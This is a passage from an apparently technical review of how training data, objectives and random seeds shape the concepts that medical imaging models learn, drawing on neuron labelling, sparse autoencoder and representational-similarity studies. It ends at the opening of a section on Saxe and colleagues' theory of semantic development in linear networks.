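The main comparison used a different labeller for each network, and each labeller included the network it labelled. Mammo-CLIP's two encoders labelled the mammography network, while the ImageNet network and the original BioClinicalBERT together labelled the ImageNet network. A difference in the labels could therefore come from the networks or from the labellers.

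The general labeller's image encoder learned from ImageNet and its text encoder from biomedical text, but apparently nobody had trained the two to match images with text, as Ghosh and colleagues did for Mammo-CLIP. This is a serious problem because, without such training, there is no reason to expect a mammogram that shows calcifications to have a representation similar to that of the word "calcification".

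Suppose a labeller in the four-image example gave each concept the same probability for every image. All the scores would be log 1, or zero, even though the neuron would still respond only to calcifications. If the probabilities varied for reasons unrelated to what the terms mean, the neuron would get an arbitrary label. Just over half the terms on the list are everyday words, so arbitrary labels would tend to be a mix of clinical and everyday terms, much like those in the ImageNet network's last layer.

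The threshold makes this worse because Mammo-CLIP produced the higher average scores, so the ImageNet network's labels had to meet a threshold set with a different labeller. When Dorszewski and colleagues gave each network its own threshold, about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer passed in all four vision transformers they studied.

The mammography network had other advantages, because the probe images and the vocabulary were both closer to its training data than to the ImageNet network's. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, which was also part of its pretraining data. Salahuddin and colleagues used the dataset's test split, so the network may not have been trained on those particular images. Some of the 369 clinical terms came from the synthetic reports on which Mammo-CLIP had trained.

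Even Mammo-CLIP is an unreliable labeller for some concepts. Ghosh and colleagues tested the version trained on both datasets in two ways. In one test, the frozen model chose the text that best matched a mammogram, which is similar to what a labeller does. The other test used a linear probe on the same frozen image encoder.

| Property | Matching image to text | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calcification (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.96 |
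| Mass (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Breast density (accuracy) | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Density has four categories, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. The image encoder clearly represents density, but the text encoder doesn't connect it with the right words. A drop in density-related labels after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about whether the network still represents density.

### The appendix runs

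In one of their additional comparisons, Salahuddin and colleagues used CLIP, a general-purpose model trained to match images with captions, to label both networks, with 5,000 ImageNet photographs as probes. This reversed the earlier result. The ImageNet network had higher average scores and more distinct labels, including more mammography terms.

The original result therefore depends on the choice of labeller and probe images. We can't conclude that the ImageNet network has more clinical concepts, because the probe images are everyday photographs, which favour the network trained on ImageNet. None of them are mammograms, so a mammography label can only be the closest available description of something else the neuron responds to.

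In another comparison, the probes were a mixture of mammograms and ImageNet photographs, and each network again had its own labeller. The mammography network did better, and no category of concept passed the threshold for the ImageNet network. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that mammography training may produce more transferable representations. A simpler explanation is a fault in the general labeller, because the ImageNet network should do well on photographs like those it trained on, and it did when CLIP was the labeller. The threshold set by the mammography network may also have contributed to the ImageNet network's failure.

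None of the comparisons used the same labeller for both networks on mammograms. Mammo-CLIP could label both, but its image encoder is one of the networks under study, so using it might favour that network. A separate labeller trained on mammograms and reports from other hospitals would be fairer.

Even a perfect labeller could not isolate the effect of the mammograms, because the extra training also added reports and a new objective. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, an EfficientNet-B5 trained on the Pittsburgh data with a simpler matching objective had a probe AUC of 0.65 for calcification, compared with 0.94 for Mammo-CLIP trained on the same data.

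### Concept lists and probe images

Labelling can find only concepts on the list. If a neuron responds to something that the list lacks, it gets the closest available term or no label at all. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measures the effect on a network trained on ImageNet by using each neuron's explanation to predict its activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports the average correlation between predicted and actual activations for three lists:

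| Concept list | Number of terms | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, visual concepts and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 |
| Most common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 |
| ImageNet classes only | 1,000 | 0.338 |

The longest list did not perform best, perhaps because it included many irrelevant words and lacked some precise names for what the photographs show. For mammography, adding more everyday words probably wouldn't help, but adding separate terms for visually distinct kinds of calcification might.

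The choice of probe images can change the labels even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network twice, using the same method but different sets of probe images. Sixty neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" with one set and "horse" with the other. Dogs appeared in 12% of the images in one set and 0.5% in the other. A neuron's strongest responses depend on which images are available, so a set with few horses may never reveal that a neuron responds to them.

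Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible for a single network, but if two networks were trained on different data, no single set of probe images can resemble both training sets equally. Researchers could run both networks on both kinds of image with a shared labeller and see whether the ranking changes. Salahuddin and colleagues ran only the photograph part of this comparison.

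Rare concepts present a statistical problem as well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived bounds on how far a score measured on probe images can differ from its true value. If the score is an AUC, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error for every concept on the list is at most

√[ log(2*C*/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)*n*) ],

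where *C* is the number of concepts, *n* is the number of probe images and ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. VinDr-Mammo's test split has 4,095 images in the version that Salahuddin and colleagues used. With their 763 concepts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 for a concept present in half the images and 0.36 for one present in 1% of them. Getting the rarer concept down to 0.07 would take about 25 times as many images.

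Salahuddin and colleagues used a different score, and actual errors are usually smaller than such bounds, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. Still, they suggest another reason the labels missed architectural distortion. The network may have seen too few examples in training, or the probe images may have contained too few to detect a neuron that responds to it. Yan and colleagues also propose resampling the probe images many times and reporting a set of plausible labels for each neuron. That would show whether "amorphous" and "eggshell" were ever clearly different labels.

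### The data used to train an SAE

An SAE's training data limits which concepts it can find, much as a list of concepts limits methods that need one. The medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained explained up to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs. Gemma 2, the model they were applied to, was unchanged, so the improvement is not evidence of how medical pretraining affects a model.

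The features also differed. On medical text, the medical SAE's features included "taste sensations" and "femur in orthopedic injuries", while a general-purpose SAE's features included "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an". A researcher who saw only the general-purpose features might conclude that Gemma 2 had few medical concepts.

The general-purpose SAE's errors are more direct evidence that it missed something in the model. O'Neill and colleagues found that a linear function of Gemma 2's representations could predict more of these errors than of the medical SAE's. The model therefore represented the missing information linearly, but the general-purpose SAE had no features for it. The paper also cites a case outside medicine, in which SAEs trained on general text lacked features for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

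The lists of example features are weaker evidence than the variance figures because the examples were selected and, in the interpretability comparison, the medical SAE had about twice as many features. One of its supposedly clinical features responds to "lapse" in both "prolapse of the mitral valve" and "uterine prolapse". It may be detecting a string of letters, just as the label "peri-implant fluid" may have come from the word "implant".

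The number of concepts researchers can name also depends on whether they look at an SAE or at the raw representation. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. A language model proposed a name for each feature, then had to use that name to identify images that activate the feature. Counting a feature as nameable if accuracy was above 70%, they found 21 distinct nameable features in an SAE and two in the raw representation. If they tried to name everything, those counts are about 0.3% of the SAE's 8,192 features and 0.4% of the 512 numbers in the raw representation.

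Researchers can also miss features because of how they name them. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Only 288 of the SAE's 16,384 features (1.8%) had descriptions that predicted their activity well. The researchers gave the language model that wrote the descriptions only text, because they doubted it could read X-rays. A feature that responded to a visual pattern that reports seldom mention would therefore have looked uninterpretable.

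### How both results can be true

The mammography study counts the clinical terms that appear as labels, while Wesp and colleagues measure how cleanly a model's best SAE features separate organs. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a neuron responds equally to calcifications and surgical clips. Neuron labelling gives it whichever term scores higher, so if "calcification" wins, the neuron adds one clinical term to the count. An SAE feature with a similar mixture would get a lower monosemanticity score if the two things appeared alongside different organs. A feature that responds only to slices with the liver and spleen can score highly on monosemanticity but adds nothing to a list of breast findings. One model could therefore have many clinical labels on neurons with mixed responses, while another has a few anatomical features with very high monosemanticity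 scores.

The tasks also require different distinctions. Organs differ in outline, whereas mammograms all show the same organ and must be distinguished by small or subtle findings within it. Generic pretraining could be enough to separate organs but not to separate an amorphous calcification from a harmless one. The generic models were not equivalent either, since ImageNet was only a small part of the data used to train DINOv3.

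This would explain the results if both measurements were sound, but the labeller problem casts doubt on the mammography result. VinDr-Mammo's annotations allow a test without a labeller. Researchers could run the ImageNet and mammography networks on the same held-out mammograms and calculate how well each neuron's activation separates images with a marked finding from those without one. They could then train an SAE on each network's representations of those images to see whether mammography training also made the features cleaner.

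## Separating the effect of training images from objective, architecture and chance

To isolate the effect of training images on a model's concepts, researchers would change only the images and keep the architecture, training objective, number of images, number of training steps and starting weights the same. If the objective uses labels, both sets of labels should be equally detailed. They would also repeat each run with several random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as image order and cropping, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much results can vary by chance.

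The comparisons of BiomedParse with DINOv3 and of the ImageNet network with the mammography network fall well short of this standard, but several other studies come closer.

### Changing the images on a similar network

Medical models often start from ImageNet weights, on the assumption that they can reuse features learned from photographs. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) cast doubt on this by finding that ImageNet weights barely improved the detection of diabetic eye disease (for one common network, the AUC was 0.967 with them and 0.964 without) and that meaningful reuse was mostly confined to the lowest layers.

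Their datasets had around 200,000 images each, and pretraining on photographs can help much more when medical images are scarce. In *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models pretrained on everyday images. On each of five medical datasets, with about 1,800 to 10,000 training images, the best of these models clearly beat one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning also changed the representations a great deal. On the skin-lesion dataset, their similarity to the pretrained representations generally fell below 0.45, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about which concepts pretraining produced, and linear probes on frozen models are more informative.

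Jonske, Kim and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Why does my medical AI look at pictures of birds?*. They assembled more than 12 million CT slices from 90,663 scans, and a smaller set of 1.28 million slices, about the size of ImageNet. They then compared contrastive pretraining on CT slices with the same kind of pretraining on natural images. Contrastive pretraining needs no labels. It trains the model to give two altered copies of an image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones.

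After fine-tuning on the smaller CT set, CT pretraining was ahead by only 0.44% (p = 0.541). The *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of pretraining had no effect, so 0.541 is no evidence of an advantage. With 1% of the fine-tuning data, the lead was 1.63% (p = 0.114). With a linear probe it was 2.07% (p = 0.025), the only one of the three differences that would be unlikely if pretraining made no difference. CT pretraining seems to make distinctions between CT slices slightly easier to read out, but fine-tuning on enough CT data can make up most of the gap.

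The advantage carried over to a CT dataset separate from the one used for pretraining, but not to other kinds of medical image, where the ImageNet models did better. "Medical" may therefore be too broad a category for predicting what a corpus will help with. Jonske and colleagues also found that CT pretraining produced features specific to CT, which remained after fine-tuning. These features corresponded to large-scale properties and structures in the images, so they are not evidence that the models had learned to recognise small lesions.

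RadImageNet is a more varied medical corpus, with 1.35 million annotated CT, MRI and ultrasound images. In *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI* (2026), Fang, Wang and colleagues at the imaging company Subtle Medical compared it with ImageNet using the same architecture, a ResNet-50. They trained linear probes on the frozen networks. The table gives the mean AUC and standard deviation over five data splits.

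| Task | RadImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Torn cruciate ligament, knee MRI | 0.955 ± 0.016 | 0.889 ± 0.014 |
| Torn meniscus, knee MRI | 0.940 ± 0.013 | 0.865 ± 0.044 |
| Breast lesion, ultrasound | 0.924 ± 0.035 | 0.910 ± 0.009 |
| Thyroid nodule, ultrasound | 0.684 ± 0.082 | 0.752 ± 0.069 |

RadImageNet did much better on the knee scans. The ultrasound differences are no larger than the variation between splits, and on thyroid nodules ImageNet had the higher AUC. Fang and colleagues attribute RadImageNet's overall advantage to medical pretraining, since the architecture was the same. However, the two datasets differ in their labels as well as their images. ImageNet's labels name everyday objects, whereas RadImageNet's include diseases and injuries, so its network had already been trained on a task much like the test tasks.

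They also tested BrainIAC, a model pretrained on brain MRI, which did worse than the ImageNet ResNet-50 on all four tasks. BrainIAC also differs in architecture and objective, so this only hints at an effect of the training images, but it fits Jonske and colleagues' finding that pretraining on a specialized medical corpus has narrow benefits.

Researchers comparing training images can easily change the objective by accident. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) used ResNet-18 throughout and found that pretraining on chest X-rays gave a probe AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for ImageNet. But the X-ray network was trained without labels and the ImageNet network with them, so either the images or the objective could explain the gap. They do not claim statistical significance because they lack the records of individual runs.

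### Where features learned from photographs fail

Generic pretraining fails most severely on images that look little like photographs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, used many kinds of medical image to test DINOv3, the photograph-trained model that produced clean organ features on CT and MRI. They froze its weights and trained only small additional networks.

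DINOv3 did well on X-rays and CT scans. On a set of 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 findings, its best AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.777 for BiomedCLIP, a model trained on figures from medical articles. On CT scans labelled with 18 abnormalities, DINOv3 reached 0.798 and CT-CLIP, a model trained on CT scans and reports, reached 0.731. CT-CLIP's lower score may be due to its small training set of about 50,000 examples.

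DINOv3 did much worse than specialised models on microscope slides of tissue. At detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, its two tested versions had AUCs of 0.840 and 0.805, compared with 0.842 for an older ImageNet network. UNI and CONCH, which had trained on tissue images, had 0.965 and 0.961. The comparison with UNI is especially useful because UNI learned without labels using the recipe of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, so the models had similar objectives but very different training images. UNI is larger than the two DINOv3 versions, but size probably doesn't explain the gap, since the larger DINOv3 version did worse than the smaller one.

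DINOv3 failed at tracing neurons through brain tissue in electron microscopy images, with error rates about ten times those of established methods. It also did very poorly at outlining tumours in PET scans, which show how actively tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Liu and colleagues suggest that features learned from photographs are too coarse for the fine boundaries between neurons. They think the features follow anatomical shape in PET scans, even though metabolic activity is what distinguishes a tumour.

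The test method may explain part of both failures. DINOv3 processed each scan slice by slice with frozen weights, while the models it was compared with were built and trained for the task. This puts DINOv3 at a disadvantage on ordinary scans too, where its best overlap score for outlining the heart was 78.2%, compared with 89.4% for a specialised network. The gap in electron microscopy is much larger, so the frozen, slice-by-slice method probably doesn't explain all of it.

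### Measuring how models arrange images

These studies mostly test whether a concept can be read out. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether different models place the same images close together, in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*. They compared 18 public image models, then trained 101 of their own in groups that differed in objective, size, seed, starting weights, patients or other details of training.

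Their main measure takes an image and finds its *k* nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the *k* other images with the most similar representations. The agreement between two models is the share of these neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all the images. With five images and *k* = 2, the calculation might look like this:

| Image | Neighbours in model 1 | Neighbours in model 2 | Share in common |
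|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, D | 0.5 |
| B | A, C | D, E | 0 |
| C | A, B | A, B | 1 |
| D | C, E | B, E | 0.5 |
| E | C, D | B, D | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5, which is what random lists would give, since each list contains two of the four other images. The study's main comparisons used 2,500 images and *k* = 10, for which random lists would share only 0.004 of their neighbours.

On chest X-rays, two public models shared an average of 9.1% of their neighbours. A network with random weights shared 3.6% with the public models, nine times the chance level. As in the CT and MRI study, even an untrained network reflects how alike the images look. For the other kinds of image, the average overlap between public models ranged from 9.1% on mammograms to 30.0% on tissue slides. Public models agreed with each other clearly more than with the random network on every kind of image except photographs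 of the retina.

In each case, the two models that agreed most shared a training recipe or starting weights. For example, UNI and Phikon-v2 both learned from tissue slides using DINOv2's recipe. They had 24.5% of their neighbours in common on chest X-rays, more than any other pair, although neither was built for X-rays. This overlap could come from the recipe or from the tissue slides, and comparing the public models can't separate the two.

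### Objective, size, patients and seed

For the main controlled experiment, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained vision transformers on the same 121,135 chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. All the models started from DINOv3 weights. There were five objectives:

- Image–report contrastive learning matches each X-ray with its written report.
- Image–image contrastive learning matches two altered copies of the same X-ray.
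- Self-distillation trains a student network to match a teacher, as in DINOv3's own training.
- Masked image modelling hides three quarters of the image and predicts the missing pixels.
- Label supervision predicts which of 13 findings are present.

The table shows the agreement between models with the same objective. The AUC is for linear probes on the smaller models, averaged over 14 labels.

| Objective | Different seeds, smaller models | Smaller and larger model | Probe AUC |
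|---|---|---|---|
| Image–report contrastive | 0.653 | 0.497 | 0.825 |
| Image–image contrastive | 0.606 | 0.482 | 0.734 |
| Self-distillation | 0.571 | 0.423 | 0.782 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.411 | 0.354 | 0.776 |
| Label supervision | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.797 |

Two label-supervised models can thus have the same images, labels, architecture and starting weights and still share fewer than one neighbour in ten. The result held in a second set of chest models trained with a different recipe. Across both sets, label-supervised models that differed only in their seed shared 6.2–10.0% of their neighbours, while models trained with the other objectives shared 41.1–80.2%.

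The effect was weaker on tissue slides. Among the smaller models, those trained with label supervision shared 0.273, compared with 0.450–0.603 for the other objectives. Among the larger models the gap was narrower, with 0.360 for label supervision and 0.371–0.468 for the rest.

The researchers suggest that predicting 13 findings constrains only the directions in the representation that separate those findings, and leaves the rest to chance. The other objectives would constrain much more, because the model has to place every image relative to many others or fill in its missing parts. In small networks trained on artificial data, label prediction led to less agreement than reconstruction, but nobody has tested the explanation in the chest models.

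The smaller chest models trained on the same images with different objectives shared only 0.091 on average. Changing the objective therefore mattered far more than changing model size for every objective except label supervision. However, size is only one aspect of architecture, and all the controlled models were vision transformers.

The researchers split the Boston patients into two groups with no overlap and trained image–image contrastive models on each. Replacing every patient changed the models' neighbours less than changing the seed did. Models shared 78.0% of their neighbours when only the patients differed, 59.4% when only the seed differed, and 59.0% when both differed.

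This is a clean but modest test of one kind of change to a corpus. Both groups came from the same hospital, and their X-rays presumably had a similar mix of diseases, machines and positions. The test also covered only one objective, with only two pairs of models for each comparison. The results suggest that the particular patients in a corpus matter little if the kind of image stays the same, but they don't show what would happen if researchers replaced the X-rays with photographs.

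They also edited the text that accompanies the images, adding a sentence on race, sex and age to every report in one version of the corpus and removing words about these characteristics in another. With the seed unchanged, image–report models trained on the edited reports shared 0.581 and 0.700 of their neighbours with a model trained on the originals. Two models trained on the original reports with different seeds shared 0.668, so the edits had about as much effect as a new seed.

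Comparing a model with its starting weights roughly indicates the effect of a larger change in training images. After self-distillation on chest X-rays, a model shared 0.146 of its neighbours with the photograph-trained model it started from, but 0.571 with a model trained on the same X-rays with another seed. Further training on X-rays therefore changed which images were neighbours much more than a new seed did. Some of this change may come from the training recipe rather than the images, since DINOv3's original objective had extra terms. Continuing training on photographs with the new recipe would show how much.

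### Runs from random weights

The main models all started from DINOv3, so some of their agreement could come from that shared starting point. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore trained one small chest model per objective from random weights. The table shows how many neighbours each small model shared with the DINOv3-initialised models.

| Objective of the random-start model | Shared with models of the same objective | Shared with models of other objectives |
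|---|---|---|
| Image–image contrastive | 0.298 | 0.063 |
| Image–report contrastive | 0.245 | 0.135 |
| Self-distillation | 0.143 | 0.123 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| Label supervision | 0.065 | 0.124 |

With both contrastive objectives, models that began from very different starting points had partly similar arrangements after training. Their agreement was less than half that between two DINOv3-initialised models. Masked image modelling showed the same pattern at a much lower level, self-distillation showed no clear difference, and label supervision showed the reverse. Averaged over the five objectives, the difference was not statistically significant.

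These runs are less conclusive than the main experiment because they used only one seed per objective and an architecture slightly different from DINOv3's. With only one seed, we don't know how closely two random-start models with the same objective would agree. The strong effect of the objective is therefore well supported only for models that share their starting weights.

The random-start models also had lower probe AUCs for four of the five objectives. The gap was largest for masked image modelling, where the AUC was 0.728 from a random start and 0.776 after earlier training on photographs. Training on photographs first thus seems to help a model learn about X-rays, even though the model keeps little of its original arrangement of X-rays.

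### Different neighbours, same readable information

When two public models share fewer than one neighbour in ten on chest X-rays, we might expect a classifier built for one to be useless on the other, and without adjustment it is. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues took classifiers for 14 labels, such as fluid around the lungs, and applied them directly to other models whose representations had the same length. The average AUC was 0.506, about the 0.5 expected by chance.

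Translating the new model's representations into the old model's with a linear map almost entirely fixed this. The researchers ran the same unlabelled X-rays through both models and used least squares to fit a matrix *W* and a constant *b* so that *xW* + *b* approximates *y*, where *x* is the new representation of an X-ray and *y* is the old one. They then applied the old classifiers, unchanged, to the translated representations. With 4,096 X-rays to fit the map, the classifiers kept 98.7% of their original AUC on average. With up to 25,000, they did slightly better than before the transfer.

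A toy example shows how both results can be true. Two models each represent an X-ray with two numbers, one for whether there is fluid around the lungs and one for which hospital took the X-ray. Model 1 gives fluid three times the weight of the hospital, and model 2 does the opposite.

| X-ray | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: fluid, hospital 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| B: fluid, hospital 2 | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
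| C: no fluid, hospital 1 | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| D: no fluid, hospital 2 | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

In model 1, the nearest neighbour of A is B, which also shows fluid. In model 2 it is C, from the same hospital. The same pattern holds for the other three images, so with *k* = 1 the two models have no neighbours in common. Yet a linear probe can read both properties perfectly from either model. Multiplying the first number by 3 and dividing the second by 3 converts model 2's representation into model 1's.

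An image's nearest neighbours depend on how much each property contributes to the distance between images, whereas a linear map can rescale each property. Two models can therefore represent the same concepts but give an image different nearest neighbours. SAEs may also be sensitive to the scale of each property. They minimise squared error, so an SAE with few features reduces its error more by describing a property that varies a lot than one that varies a little. This could be one reason why Wesp and colleagues found nearly equal probe scores for two models with very different SAE features.

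The figure of 0.987 slightly overstates how much performance the map preserved, because chance is an AUC of 0.5, not 0. If the original AUC is 0.76, keeping 0.987 of it gives 0.75, which is about 96% of the margin above chance. The map was also less successful at transferring classifiers that distinguish findings on the left from findings on the right, whose average AUC fell from 0.730 to 0.705. The test covered only labelled findings, so two models could still differ in concepts that nobody has labelled.

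### Unwanted distinctions

Real models also pick up differences between hospitals, like the model in the toy example that sorts X-rays mainly by hospital. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the public models' representations of X-rays from 79 sites. The classifiers identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857, compared with 0.319 for always guessing the most common manufacturer. They identified the institution, out of 37, with an accuracy of 0.466, compared with 0.203 for always guessing the most common institution.

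They also looked at why the models agreed more about some X-rays than others. Taken separately, the source dataset explained 48% of the variation in agreement, the view (whether the X-rays passed through the chest front to back or back to front) explained 36%, and the 14 clinical labels explained only 10%. These percentages overlap, since datasets differ in their views and diseases. The scanner classifiers are more direct evidence of what the models encode, because the percentages describe agreement between models, not how much of any one model's representation concerns the dataset.

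The models' similarity rankings also differed from a radiologist's judgment. For each of 300 sets of three X-rays, a radiologist chose which of two was clinically more similar to the third. The public models' rankings matched the radiologist's choices in 43–51% of cases, and none did significantly better than chance. A second radiologist agreed with the first in 73 of 100 cases, so the task was difficult but not arbitrary.

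None of this proves that the models learned about scanners from their training images. An untrained network might reveal the manufacturer too, if scanners produce images with different contrast or sharpness. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Mishra and Lotter, 2025) provides a better comparison because it includes DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs, alongside six pathology models. Mishra and Lotter cut tissue slides from four types of cancer into small patches and measured the distances between the patches' representations in each model.

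They used Cliff's delta, which compares two groups of distances. Here it is the probability that two patches from the same slide are closer together than two patches from different slides, minus the probability that they are farther apart. It is 0 if the slide makes no difference and 1 if patches from the same slide are always closer. They calculated it the same way for cancer type.

| Model | Same slide | Same type of cancer |
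|---|---|---|
| Six pathology models | 0.596–0.762 | 0.120–0.210 |
| DINOv2, trained on photographs | 0.367 | 0.066 |

The pathology models separated types of cancer better than DINOv2 did, but they also separated individual slides much more strongly. The slides came from a collection that none of the six models had used in pretraining, so earlier exposure to these slides does not explain the result. Some of the slide separation is useful, since one patient's tumour can look different from another's. But when Mishra and Lotter made the stain colours more uniform across the images, the slide scores fell by 5.5–20.5%, so part of the effect came from how laboratories had prepared the slides. Training on tissue may therefore strengthen both wanted and unwanted distinctions, although the models also differed in objective and size.

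Mishra and Lotter also cite work by Kömen and colleagues and by de Jong and colleagues showing that pathology models encode which hospital a slide came from. A classifier that relies on this information can fail on patients from other hospitals.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, investigated whether unwanted distinctions have their own features. They used 8,141 samples of prostate tissue, each imaged with two digitisation set-ups. Because both images showed the same tissue, any consistent difference between them had to come from the set-up. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on a pathology model's representations and used a linear classifier to find the features that best distinguished the two set-ups.

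They then set these features to zero before training another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. This improved predictions on images from other set-ups, so the features for digitisation and disease were at least partly separate. The separation was incomplete, and the best number of features to remove depended on which images they wanted predictions for. The SAE had also been trained on images from both set-ups, which made it more likely to form features for the difference between them.

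### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models' representations converge on a shared model of the world as the models grow and train on more data. If they do, the choice of corpus would matter less and less. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and captions are like different shadows of the same things, so a model that learned enough from either would end up representing the things themselves.

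In the controlled medical models of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, training with labels led to the least agreement between representations, while training with reports led to some of the most. The difference therefore isn't simply between training with and without clinical information. The result for labels also contradicts some researchers' expectation that both labels and reports would draw models towards a common, clinically meaningful representation.

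The evidence on model size is ambiguous. Among the 18 public models, larger ones agreed more with the others on chest X-rays, with a rank correlation of 0.575. But larger models also tend to have longer representations, which can raise the agreement score for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. After adjustment for length, the correlation fell to 0.274 and was no longer statistically significant. With only 18 models, and size and length so closely linked, a real effect of size could easily have gone undetected.

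More accurate models did not agree more either. RAD-DINO, BiomedCLIP and TorchXRayVision, the three best-performing models developed for medical images that include chest X-rays, were among the four most accurate at detecting findings and among the four that agreed least with the rest. If better models were converging on one arrangement of chest X-rays, we would expect agreement to increase with accuracy.

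The hypothesis also predicts that image and text models will converge. An image model given X-rays and a text model given the matching reports shared about 1.3% of their neighbours, compared with 0.8% for a random image network. This test is demanding because a report describes only a small part of what an X-ray shows, and many reports are nearly identical.

These results count against the idea that today's medical image models already arrange images in the same way. They provide less evidence about the hypothesis in the long run, since the largest public model in the study had only 1.1 billion parameters. The results also depend on the measure of similarity. Comparing nearest neighbours is strict, and other measures ranked the pairs of models differently. The success of the linear maps supports a weaker kind of convergence, in which models come to hold much of the same readable information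 but weight it differently.

The models shared some structure in how they related the findings to one another. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues combined the 18 models into a single consensus arrangement and measured the distances between the 14 labels. Labels that often occur together in patients tended to be closer together (a correlation of 0.713, compared with 0.175 when the researchers shuffled the labels among the X-rays). The ICD-10 classification of diseases did not predict the distances better than a similar shuffle. Most of the 18 models were not developed for chest X-rays, so this structure may come largely from the test images, in which patients with related findings tend to look alike.

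## How the statistics of a corpus become internal distinctions

In the medical models, findings that often occur together in patients tended to have similar representations. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows exactly how a very simple network turns such co-occurrence patterns into internal distinctions. In their theory, the training data determines which distinctions the network learns and in what order.

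### Animals, plants and singular values

The network predicts an item's properties from its name. The name enters as a list *x* with a 1 in the item's position and 0 everywhere else. One set of weights turns this list into a representation, *h* = *W*₁*x*, and a second set turns the representation into predictions, *ŷ* = *W*₂*h*. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual properties. The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds, whereas real networks also apply a non-linear step between layers.

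An example adapted from theirs has four items and seven properties:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits this table into patterns called modes. Each mode has a weight for every item and property, and a strength *s*, called its singular value. In one mode, the animals and "moves" have positive weights, while the plants and "has roots" have negative ones. This mode separates animals from plants, although neither word appears in the table.

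Because the example is regular, we can find *s*² by counting shared properties. We start with the canary's three properties, add the number it shares with each item on the same side of a distinction, and subtract the number it shares with each item on the other side. The canary shares two properties with the salmon and one with each plant. The same method works for the oak and the rose.

| Mode | *s*² | *s* | Learning time |
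|---|---|---|---|
| All four items together | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 2.65 | 2.98 |
| Animal or plant | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 1.73 | 4.31 |
| Canary or salmon | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 6.91 |
| Oak or rose | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 6.91 |

The learning time comes from Saxe and colleagues' formula

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small strength that each mode has at the start because of the random starting weights. The table gives *t* in units of τ for ε = 0.001. The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell a canary from a salmon.

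The same process shapes the representation. An item's position along a mode is its weight in that mode multiplied by √*a*, where *a* is the mode's current strength in the network and grows from ε to *s*. Until the canary–salmon mode has grown, the two animals have almost the same representation, and a linear probe would have almost nothing to separate them by. Each mode stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. A network with no layer between items and properties learns all the modes at about the same time, so the order in which modes are learned depends on depth as well as data.

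Learning the modes one after another causes temporary mistakes. If each mode finished before the next began, the network's predictions for the salmon would change like this:

| Modes learned so far | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items together | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animal or plant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

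The prediction that salmon can fly gets stronger before it disappears, even though nothing in the data supports it. Saxe and colleagues compare this to false beliefs that young children didn't learn from experience, such as that worms have bones.

### What happens when properties disappear

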